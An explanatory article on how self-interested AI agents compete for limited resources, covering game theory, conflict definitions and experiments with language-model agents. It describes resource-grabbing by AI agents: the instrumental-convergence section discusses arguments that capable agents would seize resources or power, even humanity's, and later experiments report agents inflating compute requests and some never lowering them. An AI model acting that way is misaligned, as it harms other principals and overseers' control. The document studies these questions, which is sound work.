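# Competition for limited resources among self-interested AI agents

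## Agents, objectives and scarce resources

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Agents write code, answer customers, bid in markets and arrange meetings. Many run at once for different people, and they often need the same limited resource, such as processor time, a file that only one program may change at a time, or the last free slot in a calendar. Researchers study when there is enough for everyone, what agents do when there isn't, and which rules for sharing work well. They also have to separate the causes of harm, which include the shortage itself, objectives that give an agent no reason to hold back, and mistakes by the agents.

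The problem is much older than today's language models. By 1980 distributed artificial intelligence, the study of groups of programs solving problems together, had a bidding procedure called the contract net, in which one program announces a task, others reply with offers, and the announcer picks one. Economists had studied the division of scarce goods for far longer. *Issues in Multiagent Resource Allocation* (Chevaleyre, Dunne and colleagues, 2006) surveys the field that grew out of both, in which computer scientists tend to ask how to find an allocation and economists what makes an allocation good. One example is an observation satellite that several countries or agencies jointly paid for. Every day a control centre collects their requests for photographs. The satellite could fulfil any one request alone, but may not be able to fulfil them all that day.

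### Agents and their principals

Most agents in current experiments consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, plus software that lets it act. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the basic loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with the available tools, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. Because of this loop, an agent that runs into a full disk or a busy server can retry or look for a way around the problem. Two running copies of the same design count as two agents, each with its own working context, so a single company's agents can interfere with each other.

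An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. The textbook *Foundations of computational agents* gives the example of a shopping agent that watches online venues and buys goods when the price is attractive. To do this well, the agent needs information about its principal's preferences and budget, and some information about the other agents that might bid against it.

Such an agent is *self-interested* in the sense used in game theory, the mathematical study of interaction among independent agents. It has its own description of which states of the world are good, and it acts to bring those states about. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) point out in *Multiagent Systems* that self-interested agents need not wish each other harm, or even care only about themselves. Game theorists usually represent an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to every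 outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Under uncertainty, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

An agent that books meeting rooms for one team might have a utility of 1 if the team gets a room and 0 if not. This function does not include a second team's meeting, so displacing that meeting does not lower the agent's utility, and no selfish feeling is needed to explain the result. An objective can include benefits to others, but anything it leaves out has no weight. Verbs such as "want" and "compete" also describe patterns of behaviour here, without implying feelings, and Reid and colleagues give the same warning about their own vocabulary.

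A language-model agent may interpret its principal's instructions differently from what the principal meant, a mismatch that Reid and colleagues call the specification-execution gap. If an agent drains a shared account, it may have served its principal's interest at everyone else's expense, or it may have misjudged that interest. The two cases can look identical to an outside observer, but they call for different remedies.

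### Where agents of different principals meet

Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups about the market in mid-2026. Few organisations had deliberately connected their agents to one another, but agents working for different people in the same organisation could still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Between organisations, contributors to open-source projects already run coding agents in parallel on one codebase, and retailers' pricing systems respond to each other's prices many times a day. Tesla's Autobidder, which does not run on a language model, bids in the electricity market on behalf of the Hornsdale battery in South Australia.

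The framework sorts deployments by how much common governance the agents are subject to, which largely determines who can ration a resource. A company that owns every agent can impose a quota on all of them. Where several organisations share an environment under agreed terms, a quota needs either their agreement or a platform with the power to set it. The open internet has no central authority, and each service can protect only itself.

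The code-hosting service GitHub is an example of a single shared system under pressure. In its availability report for May, GitHub (2026) attributed its rapid traffic growth largely to AI-assisted and agentic software development. The company had begun expanding its capacity tenfold in October 2025. By February 2026, it was planning for thirty times its current scale, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*.

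### Properties of resources

How agents compete for a resource depends on whether it is *rival* and whether it is *excludable*. A resource is rival if one agent's use leaves less for the others. Agents have no need to compete for a resource that isn't rival. Once a satellite has taken a photograph, for example, every agency that asked for it can have a copy. A resource is excludable if someone can keep users out, which makes it possible to enforce an allocation. Rival resources that are difficult to exclude users from, such as a fishery or an unmetered server, are *common-pool resources*.

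*Divisibility* determines whether agents can split the resource or must take turns. Resources also differ in whether they return unchanged when released, refill over time, or are permanently used up. An agent may *hold* a resource for a while or *consume* it at once. A rival can wait for a held resource or try to seize it, but cannot recover one that has been consumed, such as burned fuel.

The table applies these distinctions to five rival resources that AI agents use. GPUs are the chips that run most AI models, a file lock reserves a file for one program, and an API quota limits how many requests an agent may send to an online service.

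| Resource | Can someone exclude users? | Divisible? | What happens after use | Held or consumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | Yes, through accounts and a scheduler | Yes, by time or share of the chip | The hour is gone, used or idle; the chip remains | Held while the job runs |
| File lock | Only partly; some programs can ignore or delete it | No | Available again on release | Held |
| API quota | Yes, by access key; not among agents that share a key | Yes, request by request | Gone until the next reset | Consumed |
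| Shared battery | Yes, with a meter and a switch | Yes, continuously | Empty until the next charge | Consumed |
| Booking | Yes, through the provider's calendar | Usually not | Lapses with the date, even if nobody turns up | Held for the slot |

Several of these entries would change under different rules. Chevaleyre and colleagues treat divisibility and sharability as depending on the allocation system as much as on the resource. For example, 10,000 litres of orange juice is a continuous quantity, but a market may sell it only in 200 units of 50 litres. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020) attributes a similar view to Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities govern shared resources. They held that rivalry and excludability come in degrees and depend on the technology and institutions of the time. For instance, separate access keys turn an API account that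 a team of agents can use up together into individual allowances.

On 9 April 2026, a bug in GitHub's coding-agent service applied a rate limit meant for one installation to all users (GitHub, 2026). This in effect merged many separate quotas into one, so heavy use in one place shut out people who had used very little. Across four waves of disruption, about 84% of requests for new agent sessions were delayed, and the wait peaked at 54 minutes, compared with the normal 15 to 40 seconds. A surge in traffic also contributed to the disruption.

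### Scarcity and contention

A resource's *capacity* is how much of it agents can use at once or over a given period. The resource is *scarce* when the agents together want more than its capacity. If agent *i* wants an amount *d*ᵢ and the capacity is *c*, this means the sum of all the *d*ᵢ is greater than *c*.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each work for a different principal. Each has a job that needs ten hours on the same machine, and 20 hours remain before their shared deadline. A job that misses the deadline is worth nothing to its principal. The machine can do at most one hour of this work per hour, so it can finish any two of the jobs in time, but under no schedule can it finish all three, which need 30 hours in total. The machine's time could be divided equally, but each agent would then get six hours and forty minutes, and none of the jobs would be finished.

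*Contention* is a weaker condition, in which several agents claim the same resource, whether or not there is enough of it. Two agents that each need a file lock for five minutes during the next hour may contend for it, but together they need only ten of the sixty minutes, so one waits briefly and both finish. *ClashBench* (2026), a benchmark of 268 cases in which a new task runs into one already under way, accordingly does not count sharing in itself as a conflict. Agents are in conflict only when no reachable outcome satisfies every agent's goal.

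Contention can still do damage if the agents handle it badly. *ToolSched* (2026) describes agents that run on one computer in separate containers, which are software partitions that keep programs from interfering with each other. The agents still share the computer's memory and processor time, but the containers hide them from each other, so an agent whose command fails for lack of memory can see the failure but not its cause. People who share a machine usually notice the problem and talk to each other, but an agent may retry repeatedly, adding to the load each time.

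It is hard to say how often agents run into such trouble. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents manage changing workloads, searched the records of 390 trials for text suggesting resource problems. It found signs of disk exhaustion in 56 trials, exhausted process tables or file descriptors in 47, file-lock contention in 29 and port collisions in 12. A match could reflect a real failure, a problem the system had already recovered from, or a phrase in the model's reasoning. The benchmark therefore derives no rate from these counts, which support only the claim that contention occurs when agents share a container.

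Scarcity also depends on how broadly the resource is defined. GitHub (2026) reported that in August 2026 it moved 33% of the jobs in its automation service from a strained cluster of machines to spare capacity elsewhere. Peak processor use in the cluster's cache fell from 98% to 80%.

### Externalities, equilibrium and efficiency

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that an agent's action brings to others and that the agent does not take into account. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give an example from internet traffic. Under TCP, the protocol that governs most of this traffic, a sender that detects congestion transmits more slowly for a while. A defective version would keep sending at full speed. For two users, each running one version or the other, the average delays in milliseconds are as follows, with the first user's delay first.

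| | Second user backs off | Second user does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First user backs off** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **First user does not** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

When both users back off, each has a delay of 1 millisecond. If the first user then stops backing off, their delay falls to 0 and the second user's rises to 4. If the second user had already stopped, the first user's delay would fall from 4 to 3 and the second's would rise from 0 to 3. In both cases, the first user saves one millisecond and adds three to the second user's delay. Those three milliseconds are the externality, which a user who considers only their own delay ignores.

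This spillover also occurs on a larger scale on public services. GitHub (2026) reported that on 8 June 2026 a surge of abusive automated traffic, not necessarily from AI agents, slowed parts of its site for about two hours. People who had sent none of that traffic lost access. About 17% of signed-out requests to the affected pages failed, with a peak of roughly 34%.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. In symbols, the choices *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) form an equilibrium if, for every agent *i* and every alternative *s*ᵢ′,

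*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ′, *s*₋ᵢ),

where *u*ᵢ is the agent's utility and *s*₋ᵢ stands for what all the others do. In the traffic example utility is the delay with a minus sign. The only equilibrium is the cell in which neither user backs off, because a user who returned to the correct version alone would go from 3 milliseconds to 4. Every other cell contains at least one user who could save a millisecond by switching. Letting the two talk beforehand changes nothing if they meet only once, though they may start to back off if they expect to meet again indefinitely.

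The user with the defective version gets a shorter delay, whereas an agent like the one in the container, which keeps retrying on a machine with no free memory, often slows its own work along with everybody else's. Better information might therefore be enough to stop the agent. The traffic users still end up with delays of 3 each, even though they already know everything relevant.

An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no change can make one agent better off without making another worse off. The equilibrium at 3 and 3 is not Pareto efficient, since 1 and 1 is better for both users. The other three outcomes are, including the unequal ones. At 0 and 4, for example, any change that helps the slower user hurts the faster one. Pareto efficiency is therefore not a measure of fairness. The criterion is this weak because utilities have no common unit. Multiplying all of one agent's utilities by 1,000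 doesn't affect its choices but can change which outcome has the highest total. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare the problem to payments in several currencies with unknown exchange rates. Ten units of one currency and three of another are better than nine and three at any exchange rate, but most other comparisons depend on the rates.

With A, B and C, every allocation that completes two jobs is Pareto efficient. The equal split is not, because giving A and B ten hours each would help both of them without hurting C, whose job would miss the deadline either way. Pareto efficiency does not determine which two jobs should finish, but it can be used to measure the loss caused by the shortage alone, which is exactly one job. If two or three jobs miss the deadline, the extra losses come from how the agents, or the rule that governs them, used the twenty hours.

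## When agents' goals cannot all be achieved

Whether several agents can all succeed depends on what counts as success for each of them. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, define a goal as the set of all states of the world in which the agent has what it wants. If a person's goal is to be at work, the set includes states where the car is in the office car park and states where it is still at home, because the person could have taken a taxi.

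Let *G*ᵢ be the goal of agent *i*, and let *R* be the set of states that the agents could bring about from the present one if they coordinated perfectly. The agents are in conflict when no state lies in *R* and in every goal at once:

*R* ∩ *G*₁ ∩ … ∩ *G*ₙ = ∅.

Sometimes the goals contradict each other, as when two agents each need to be the only program writing to a file at noon. In other cases the goals are logically compatible, but circumstances prevent the agents from achieving them all. For example, A, B and C cannot all finish their jobs by the deadline because the jobs need 30 hours and the machine has only 20 left.

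### Cooperation, compromise and conflict

Zlotkin and Rosenschein use the example of a married couple who share one car. On a weekday they have to get to different workplaces, and either would drive straight to work if the other didn't need the car. The husband can take a detour to drop his wife off and then drive on to his own office. This is a *compromise*, in which the agents can reach a state that satisfies everyone, but at least one of them has to do more than it would alone. At the weekend the husband wants to do carpentry in the garage, where the car is parked, and his wife wants to drive to a baseball game. Her trip saves him the trouble of moving the car. This encounter is *cooperative*, since both can have what they want and neither has to do more than they would alone. If each needed the car at their own office at noon, no plan would satisfy both, and they would be in conflict.

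How much extra an agent will accept depends on what the paper calls the *worth* of its goal, the highest cost it would accept to reach it. In one example, two agents rearrange blocks, and the lowest-cost plan that satisfies both has one role that costs 6 and another that costs 2. The goals are worth 3 to one agent and 6 to the other, so their combined worth of 9 exceeds the total cost of 8 by one unit. A lottery can give each agent half of that unit. The agent with the worth of 3 takes the light role with probability 7/8 and the heavy one otherwise, for an expected cost of 2.5, while the other agent's expected cost is 5.5. Because the agent that values its goal more bears more of the expected cost, both have a reason to understate their goals' worth.

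If the two worths had added up to less than 8, no deal would have suited both agents. Zlotkin and Rosenschein formally count that as a conflict too, even though the agents could reach a state that satisfies both goals. Their wider definition is useful for predicting whether agents will agree to a deal, but it groups goals that cannot both be achieved with goals that are too expensive to achieve together. A subsidy or a cheaper plan can help only in the second case. Here, "conflict" means only that no reachable state satisfies both goals.

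Much ordinary contention is compromise. In another example in the paper, three agents share a resource, such as a communication line, that two of them can use at a time. Two agents need it for two time units each, and the third needs it for three. Any of them would finish without waiting if it were alone. Together they need seven units of use, and one agent has to wait two time units, but all three finish. If there is a deadline after three time units, the line can supply only six units of use, so the same agents are in conflict.

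*Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), a paper on self-driving cars, defines two agents as being in conflict if each could achieve its goals with the other's help but they cannot both achieve all of them. An agent whose job needs 30 hours when only 20 remain would fail even if no other agent used the machine, so it has no conflict with the others under this definition. The set-based formula would report a conflict for any group that included such an agent. It therefore makes sense to check that an agent could have succeeded with the whole resource to itself before blaming competition for its failure.

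Damm and colleagues also study conflicts that exist only in an agent's beliefs. Car A is approaching an obstacle on a two-lane highway while car B comes up from behind in the other lane. A prefers to change lanes after B has passed if B is fast, and in front of B if B is slow. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its laser sensor indicates that B is slow, so no single plan works in both situations A considers possible. If B reports its speed and A trusts the report, the conflict is resolved. The proposed procedure therefore starts with sharing observations. If that isn't enough, the cars share their plans, then their goals, and finally negotiate over which goals to give up. Each step requires more cooperation and gives up more privacy. In the example where communication doesn't resolve the conflict, both cars keep their goal of avoiding a collision, B keeps its speed, and A has to wait.

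### Goals that fit in pairs but not all together

A group can be in conflict even though no two of its members are. A, B and C are an example, since the machine has time for any two of their jobs but not all three. The same can happen in larger groups. If ten agents each need a ninth of a server's memory, any nine of them fit but all ten do not. An administrator who checked every pair of agents would find all 45 pairs compatible and miss the conflict.

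Damm and colleagues define conflict for two agents and treat any others as part of the environment. Under this definition, which of the three jobs' agents are in conflict depends on whose hours are treated as fixed. If C's ten hours are fixed, only ten remain, and A and B are in conflict. If A's hours are fixed, the conflict is between B and C. Nothing about the machine determines which pair is really in conflict or which agent is the surplus one.

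How many agents can succeed is easier to settle. Suppose there is one resource with capacity *c*, each agent needs a certain amount of it, and anything less is useless. List the needs from smallest to largest, *d*₁ ≤ *d*₂ ≤ … ≤ *d*ₙ. The greatest number of agents that can succeed together is the largest *k* for which

*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ ≤ *c*.

Serving the agents with the smallest needs first always satisfies the most agents. Any group of *m* agents needs at least as much in total as the *m* agents with the smallest needs, so if there is enough for some group of *m* agents, there is also enough for the *m* with the smallest needs.

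If five agents need 4, 6, 9, 12 and 15 hours on a machine with 20 hours available, serving the smallest jobs first completes three of them, using 19 hours. Serving the largest first completes only two, because after the 15-hour job only the 4-hour job still fits. No rule could complete four, because even the four smallest jobs need 31 hours. Scarcity therefore makes two failures unavoidable, and the largest-first rule causes a third.

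The result depends on its assumptions. When jobs have different deadlines, the order of the work matters as well as its amount. A six-hour job due in six hours and a three-hour job due in ten can both finish on time if the longer one goes first, but starting with the shorter one makes the longer one late. When agents need memory and processor time in different proportions, there may be no single way to rank their requests from small to large. Counting goals also treats them all as equally important. A principal whose 15-hour job is worth more than everyone else's combined would have good reason to object to smallest-first. If small requests keep arriving, a large one may never be served.

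### Cases that test the definition

Agents with identical instructions can still have conflicting goals. If two agents with different principals are each told to "get the last slot on Friday", one agent's goal is the set of states in which the first principal has the slot, and the other's is the set in which the second principal has it. These sets don't overlap, so the agents can't both succeed. But two agents trying to get the same server back online have the same set of states as their goal, so if either succeeds, both goals are achieved.

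Opposed goals may also be compatible. A buyer's agent wants a low price and a seller's agent a high one, but if the buyer's goal is to pay at most 100 and the seller's is to receive at least 80, any price from 80 to 100 satisfies both. If neither has a threshold and each wants the best price it can get, the buyer's ideal is to pay nothing, and no price is ideal for both.

An agent that needs ten hours of machine time is satisfied with ten, so enough extra capacity will end any conflict among agents like it. An agent instructed to make a forecast as accurate as possible might always have a use for more time. If only the best attainable result counts as achieving its goal, two such agents sharing a machine are in conflict however large the machine is. Zlotkin and Rosenschein set such cases aside by assuming that an agent either achieves its goal or doesn't. For agents that always want more,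 measuring how much each one loses by sharing is more informative, and the loss may be modest. If an agent's utility is proportional to the square root of its hours, half the machine's time gives it about 71% of the utility it would get from all of it.

Time-sharing removes many apparent conflicts. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) describes a plan for responding to an earthquake, in which one action evacuates an area and another builds a shelter there. The two actions can't overlap, because building can start only once the area is empty, but they work well in sequence. The paper counts a goal as achieved if it holds at any point during the plan, whereas Zlotkin and Rosenschein look at the state at the end. Two agents that each need sole use of a test machine can't both have it at the end of the day, but each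 could have used it for an hour by then. A definition based on end states therefore has to include the history in the state, as in the example of the shared line, where the state records how long each agent has used the line.

Agents are less likely to conflict when their goals allow substitutes. Two agents told to book Room 4 at three o'clock are in conflict, but two agents told to find any room that afternoon may not be. A principal who names a particular room when any would do can therefore create an unnecessary conflict. Agents can also reduce the total amount of a resource they need by combining work. Suppose the first five hours of each of the three jobs go into preparing the same data. If the agents do this once and share the result, the jobs take 5 + 3 × 5 = 20 hours, and all three finish. The test for a conflict, in ClashBench as here, therefore depends on how thoroughly one searches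 the possible plans.

### Zero-sum and mixed-motive situations

In a conflict, at least one agent must fall short of its goals, but the agents may still agree about some things. A situation is *zero-sum* if the agents' utilities add up to the same total in every outcome, which can be set to zero by shifting the utility scales. With two agents, one's gain is then the other's loss, so they never both prefer one outcome to another. In a *mixed-motive* situation, the agents' interests conflict over some choices and coincide over others.

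Two agents that want the last slot in a booking service are in a zero-sum situation if one of them is certain to get it. The outcomes are then worth 1 and 0, or 0 and 1. But if their repeated requests could crash the service and leave both with nothing, they have mixed motives, because they compete for the slot but would both prefer a coin toss to a crash. The two internet users in the previous section also have mixed motives, because their delays total 2 milliseconds if both back off and 6 if neither does.

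For A, B and C, the total is 2 if two jobs finish and 0 under the equal split, so they too share an interest in not wasting the machine. Once they agree to finish two jobs, the total is fixed, and all that remains is the zero-sum question of whose job to drop. Even then, A and B could do well by siding against C, which isn't possible with only two agents.

Dividing a fixed number of hours between two agents isn't necessarily zero-sum, because an hour may be worth more to one than to the other. Every hour that A gets is an hour that B doesn't get, but an eleventh hour is useless to A and could be the one that B needs to finish.

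### Cooperating up to a point

Agents with incompatible goals can still agree to toss a coin, with the winner free to pursue its goal and the loser standing aside. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that they can often do better by working together first and tossing the coin afterwards. In their example, two agents want the same block moved to different places, and both want the two blocks in another stack swapped. Each agent's overall goal is worth 12 units of effort to it. Achieving that goal alone would take 10 units, 8 for the swap and 2 for moving the disputed block. If the agents do the swap together, it takes only 2 units each.

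If the agents toss a coin at the start, each has a half chance of gaining 12 − 10 = 2, so its expected utility is 1. If they do the swap together and then toss, each incurs a cost of 2, and the winner incurs another 2 to move the block. The expected utility is then ½ × (12 − 2) − 2 = 3. (Zlotkin and Rosenschein print 4 in their worked example, but this leaves out the loser's share of the swap, and their general formula gives 3.) If the goal were worth 8 instead of 12, neither agent would act alone, since the cost would exceed the goal's worth, but cooperating before the toss would still give each an expected utility of 1.

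The agents' goals are still incompatible after the swap, but the agents gain because only part of each goal was in dispute. An agent that stopped dealing with the others when it discovered the conflict would also lose the easy swap. The three agents on the machine can use the same approach. If they draw lots for the two places, each has a two-thirds chance of finishing, whereas none of them can finish under the equal split.

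Agents sometimes prefer to gamble even when they could all achieve their goals. In a larger version of the block example, a joint plan achieves both goals and gives each agent a gain of 2. If the agents instead cooperate only on the easy parts and toss a coin for the rest, the winner gains 12 and the loser loses 4, for an average gain of 4. The gamble is better because the goals are barely worth the work they take, so giving one up saves a lot of work. A rule that satisfies every goal whenever possible can therefore leave all the agents worse off by their own measure.

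Tossing a fair coin to decide which agent achieves its goal maximises the product of the two agents' gains, but if one agent has more to gain, the sum is highest when that agent wins. The scheme also requires both agents to keep their word, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume, even though the loser has a motive to keep pursuing its goal. An agent whose goal is already satisfied, as is often the case for one that already holds a resource, has no reason to accept a toss.

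### Why agents with unrelated goals may want the same resources

So far the agents have needed the same resource because their tasks happened to require it. According to a well-known argument, capable agents will tend to compete for resources almost whatever their goals are. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) and summarised it in a conference talk in March 2008. Even a robot that only plays chess, Omohundro (2009) said in *AGI-08 Talk*, would try to steal resources unless its designers were very careful. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

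1. The agent chooses the actions that best serve its objective.
2. For almost any objective, having more of certain resources helps. Omohundro lists space, time, free energy and matter.
3. The objective gives little or no weight to what others need those resources for.
4. Acquiring them costs the agent less, measured by its own objective, than they bring in.
5. The resources are limited and rival.

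If premises 1 to 4 hold, the agent will try to acquire the resources. If they hold for several agents and premise 5 also holds, agents with unrelated final goals will interfere with each other. The goal of having resources is then *instrumental*, meaning that the agent pursues it as a means to something else, and *convergent*, because many different final goals lead to it.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this mathematically. It divides the world into regions and gives an agent a pool of resources that it can use for actions in any region. Some actions return more resources than they consume. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for each region, and it is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there affects that sum.

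One theorem shows that if an agent is indifferent to a region and can extract resources there without lasting loss, using only what its plans elsewhere leave spare, then at least one of its best plans involves extraction. Other plans that leave the region alone may be equally good. Another theorem shows that every best plan involves extraction if the extracted resources would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could. This remains true even if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's condition could matter to it.

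A toy example shows how thoroughly an agent can strip resources from a region it does not value. Each region is a string of ones and zeros. The agent can destroy a digit to get a unit of energy, then use that energy to turn a zero into a one. It wants as many ones as possible across all regions except one, which it gives no weight. If the other regions start with enough zeros, the agent destroys every digit in the unweighted region, or all but one.

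Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer two objections. The first is that a powerful AI system would leave humanity's resources alone because resources are so abundant elsewhere. In the model, however much is available elsewhere, an agent that can use still more will also take the nearby resources unless taking them uses up more resources than it yields. The second objection is that trade and cooperation are also useful for most goals. This is true in the model, but only while an agent gains more by trading than by taking, which depends on the balance of power.

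These theorems concern a single agent that finds the best possible plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model offers little insight into agents with limited reasoning ability. It accounts for other agents only by assuming that the first agent can predict the results of its own actions in regions where the others are present. The theorems therefore support the claim that a resource is worth taking under certain conditions, but they don't describe what happens when several equally capable agents try to take it.

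Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, disputes the inference that agents will pursue resources because resources are useful. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but most don't try to become one because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. An AI system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first. Premise 2 in the list above can therefore be true while premise 4 is false.

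Gallow also tests the argument formally by giving an imaginary superintelligence random desires. How much the agent likes each possible world is independent of how much it likes any other, and is distributed symmetrically around the same expected value. Given any two options, such as seizing resources or leaving them, this agent is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options or several stages, Gallow finds that the agent leans towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later, but none of these amounts to a general tendency to acquire resources.

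In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original claim. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over final outcomes that it can bring about. If one option allows everything that another allows and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to take the first option. If the extra power extends the range in every direction, the agent takes it with probability 1, because it can improve on whatever it would have done with less power by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Money, energy and computing power come close to extending the range in this way, though Tarsney notes that treating them as useful for every goal is an idealisation.

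The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what an agent can care about. Gallow's agent may care about how it reaches an outcome. A world in which it calculated digits of π without interruption is different from one in which it first spent a week acquiring computers, and it might prefer either. The two options then have no outcomes in common, so neither offers everything the other does, and Tarsney's theorems don't apply. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, and it can reach the same ones by different routes. Software agents that principals judge mainly by their results seem closer to Tarsney's picture, but this is a claim about how people specify tasks, and neither set of theorems can establish it.

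Tarsney also concedes that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and that the options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. The prediction is stronger for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but an agent with a quota on a shared server is not in that position. Thorstad (2024), in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, is more sceptical about such formal results and argues that they give little support to fears of catastrophe. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

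Premise 3 can also hold to different degrees. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. The theorem on partial concern makes this point precise. A small concern for others protects them when the gains from taking their resources are small, but not when the gains are large enough.

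For the agents in the running example, whether premise 2 holds depends largely on whether the objective has an upper limit. A's job takes ten hours and is worth nothing until it is complete. Further hours add nothing, so premise 2 stops being true at ten. It would still hold beyond that point if the principal asked for the most accurate result possible, and it could hold if A were unsure how long its job would take. An agent that estimates a 90% chance of finishing in ten hours and a 99% chance in fourteen has a reason to claim the extra four. Nine times out of ten it won't need them, but if holding unused hours has no downside for the agent, its objective gives it no reason to leave them for B.

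## Crowding and deadlock when capacity is fixed

A single agent that claims four spare hours as a precaution does limited harm. When many agents choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices, their claims can add up to far more than the resource can supply. The simplest case is a resource whose capacity does not depend on past use. A server that received too many requests at noon has the same capacity at one o'clock, whereas an overfished sea has fewer fish the next year.

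### Congestion games and the price of anarchy

In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal described a class of games in which each agent chooses among resources, and the cost of using a resource depends only on how many agents use it. For example, a tenth user slows a server by the same amount whoever that user is. Rosenthal proved that every such *congestion game* with finitely many agents has at least one Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises.

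The proof is short. Let *c*ᵣ(*k*) be the cost to each user of resource *r* when *k* agents use it, let *n*ᵣ be the number using it now, and define

Φ = Σᵣ [*c*ᵣ(1) + *c*ᵣ(2) + … + *c*ᵣ(*n*ᵣ)].

When an agent moves from resource *r* to resource *s*, its cost changes from *c*ᵣ(*n*ᵣ) to *c*ₛ(*n*ₛ + 1). The sum Φ loses the first term and gains the second, so it changes by the same amount as the agent's cost. Every move that lowers the agent's own cost therefore lowers Φ. Since there are finitely many arrangements, agents who make such moves one at a time eventually run out of them and reach an equilibrium. But Φ is not the agents' total cost, so this argument doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is a good one.

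The economist Arthur Pigou's classic example of two roads also applies to computers. Suppose a great many agents each have one job, which they can run on their own machine in an hour or on a shared server in *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of agents using the server. The server never takes more than an hour, so at equilibrium everyone uses it, *x* is 1, and the average delay is 1 hour. If half the agents stayed on their own machines, they would still wait an hour, but the other half would wait only half an hour, for an average of 3/4 of an hour. This is the best possible split, since the average delay, (1 − *x*) + *x*², is lowest at *x* = ½. It is unstable because any agent on its own machine could save half an hour by switching, and would ignore the small delay it added for everyone already on the server.

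The *price of anarchy* is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, here 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that with many small users and delays that grow linearly with load, the ratio never exceeds 4/3, however complicated the network. The ratio can be much higher when delays grow more steeply. If the server took *x*¹⁰ hours, the equilibrium average would still be 1, but the best possible average would be about 0.28, so the price of anarchy would be about 3.5. Many real servers behave more like this, running well until they are nearly full and then slowing sharply.

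Adding capacity can increase delay, a result known as Braess's paradox. In a standard version, two routes each have one stretch that always takes an hour and another that takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the traffic uses it. Traffic splits evenly, and every trip takes an hour and a half. An instant link is then added that lets travellers use both variable stretches and skip the fixed ones. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) describes the resulting equilibrium, in which everyone takes the new route. Every trip then takes two hours, and no one gains by switching back because the old routes also take two hours. The extra half-hour comes entirely from the travellers' incentives, since the link only added capacity.

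Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had language-model agents play a repeated routing game of this kind, copied from an experiment in which human players gradually approached equilibrium. The agents' behaviour depended heavily on how the prompt presented earlier rounds. They came closer to equilibrium, and switched routes less, when they received a summary instead of a full transcript, when they saw how much better they could have done instead of their raw payoff, and when they saw little about others' choices. In a network with Braess's paradox, everyone's trips get longer as play approaches equilibrium, so a prompt that improves the agents' individual play can leave the group worse off.

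Agents also sometimes do better than they would at equilibrium. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents sharing a network tended to cooperate when their prompts covered several rounds and presented the situation as one where all could gain. The equilibrium describes the agents' incentives well, but it predicts the behavior of current language models less reliably.

### A server that punishes everyone for overuse

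Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a congestion rule set by the system's designers. Five agents, which handle images, text, video, code and voice, share a server with 20 units of computing power per round. Each requests between 2 and 8 units. If the requests total 20 or less, every agent gets what it asked for. If the total, *X*, is more than 20, the server multiplies each request by (20/*X*)². If all five ask for 4 units, each gets 4, but if all five ask for 8, the total is 40 and each gets only 2.

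Under this rule, an agent always gets more by asking for more. If the other four ask for 4 units each, the fifth gets 4 by asking for 4 but about 5.6 by asking for 8, while the others drop to about 2.8 each. In an overload, an agent gains by raising its request as long as that request is smaller than the others' requests combined, which the limits of 2 and 8 guarantee. If agents care only about their own allocations, the only equilibrium is for all of them to ask for 8, which wastes half the server's capacity. The two internet users who both refuse to back off are in the same trap. A milder rule that multiplied requests by 20/*X* would give each agent 4 units even if all of them asked for 8, so the waste comes from the incentive to ask for more combined with the penalty for overload, not from scarcity.

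Huang and colleagues compared three prompts. The first ranked the agents' own task quality above avoiding the penalty, the second reversed the order, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. Each condition ran for five rounds, with three repetitions. The second and third prompts reduced losses compared with the first, but none eliminated them, even though the agents received a report on allocations and reductions after every round. Some agents never lowered their requests.

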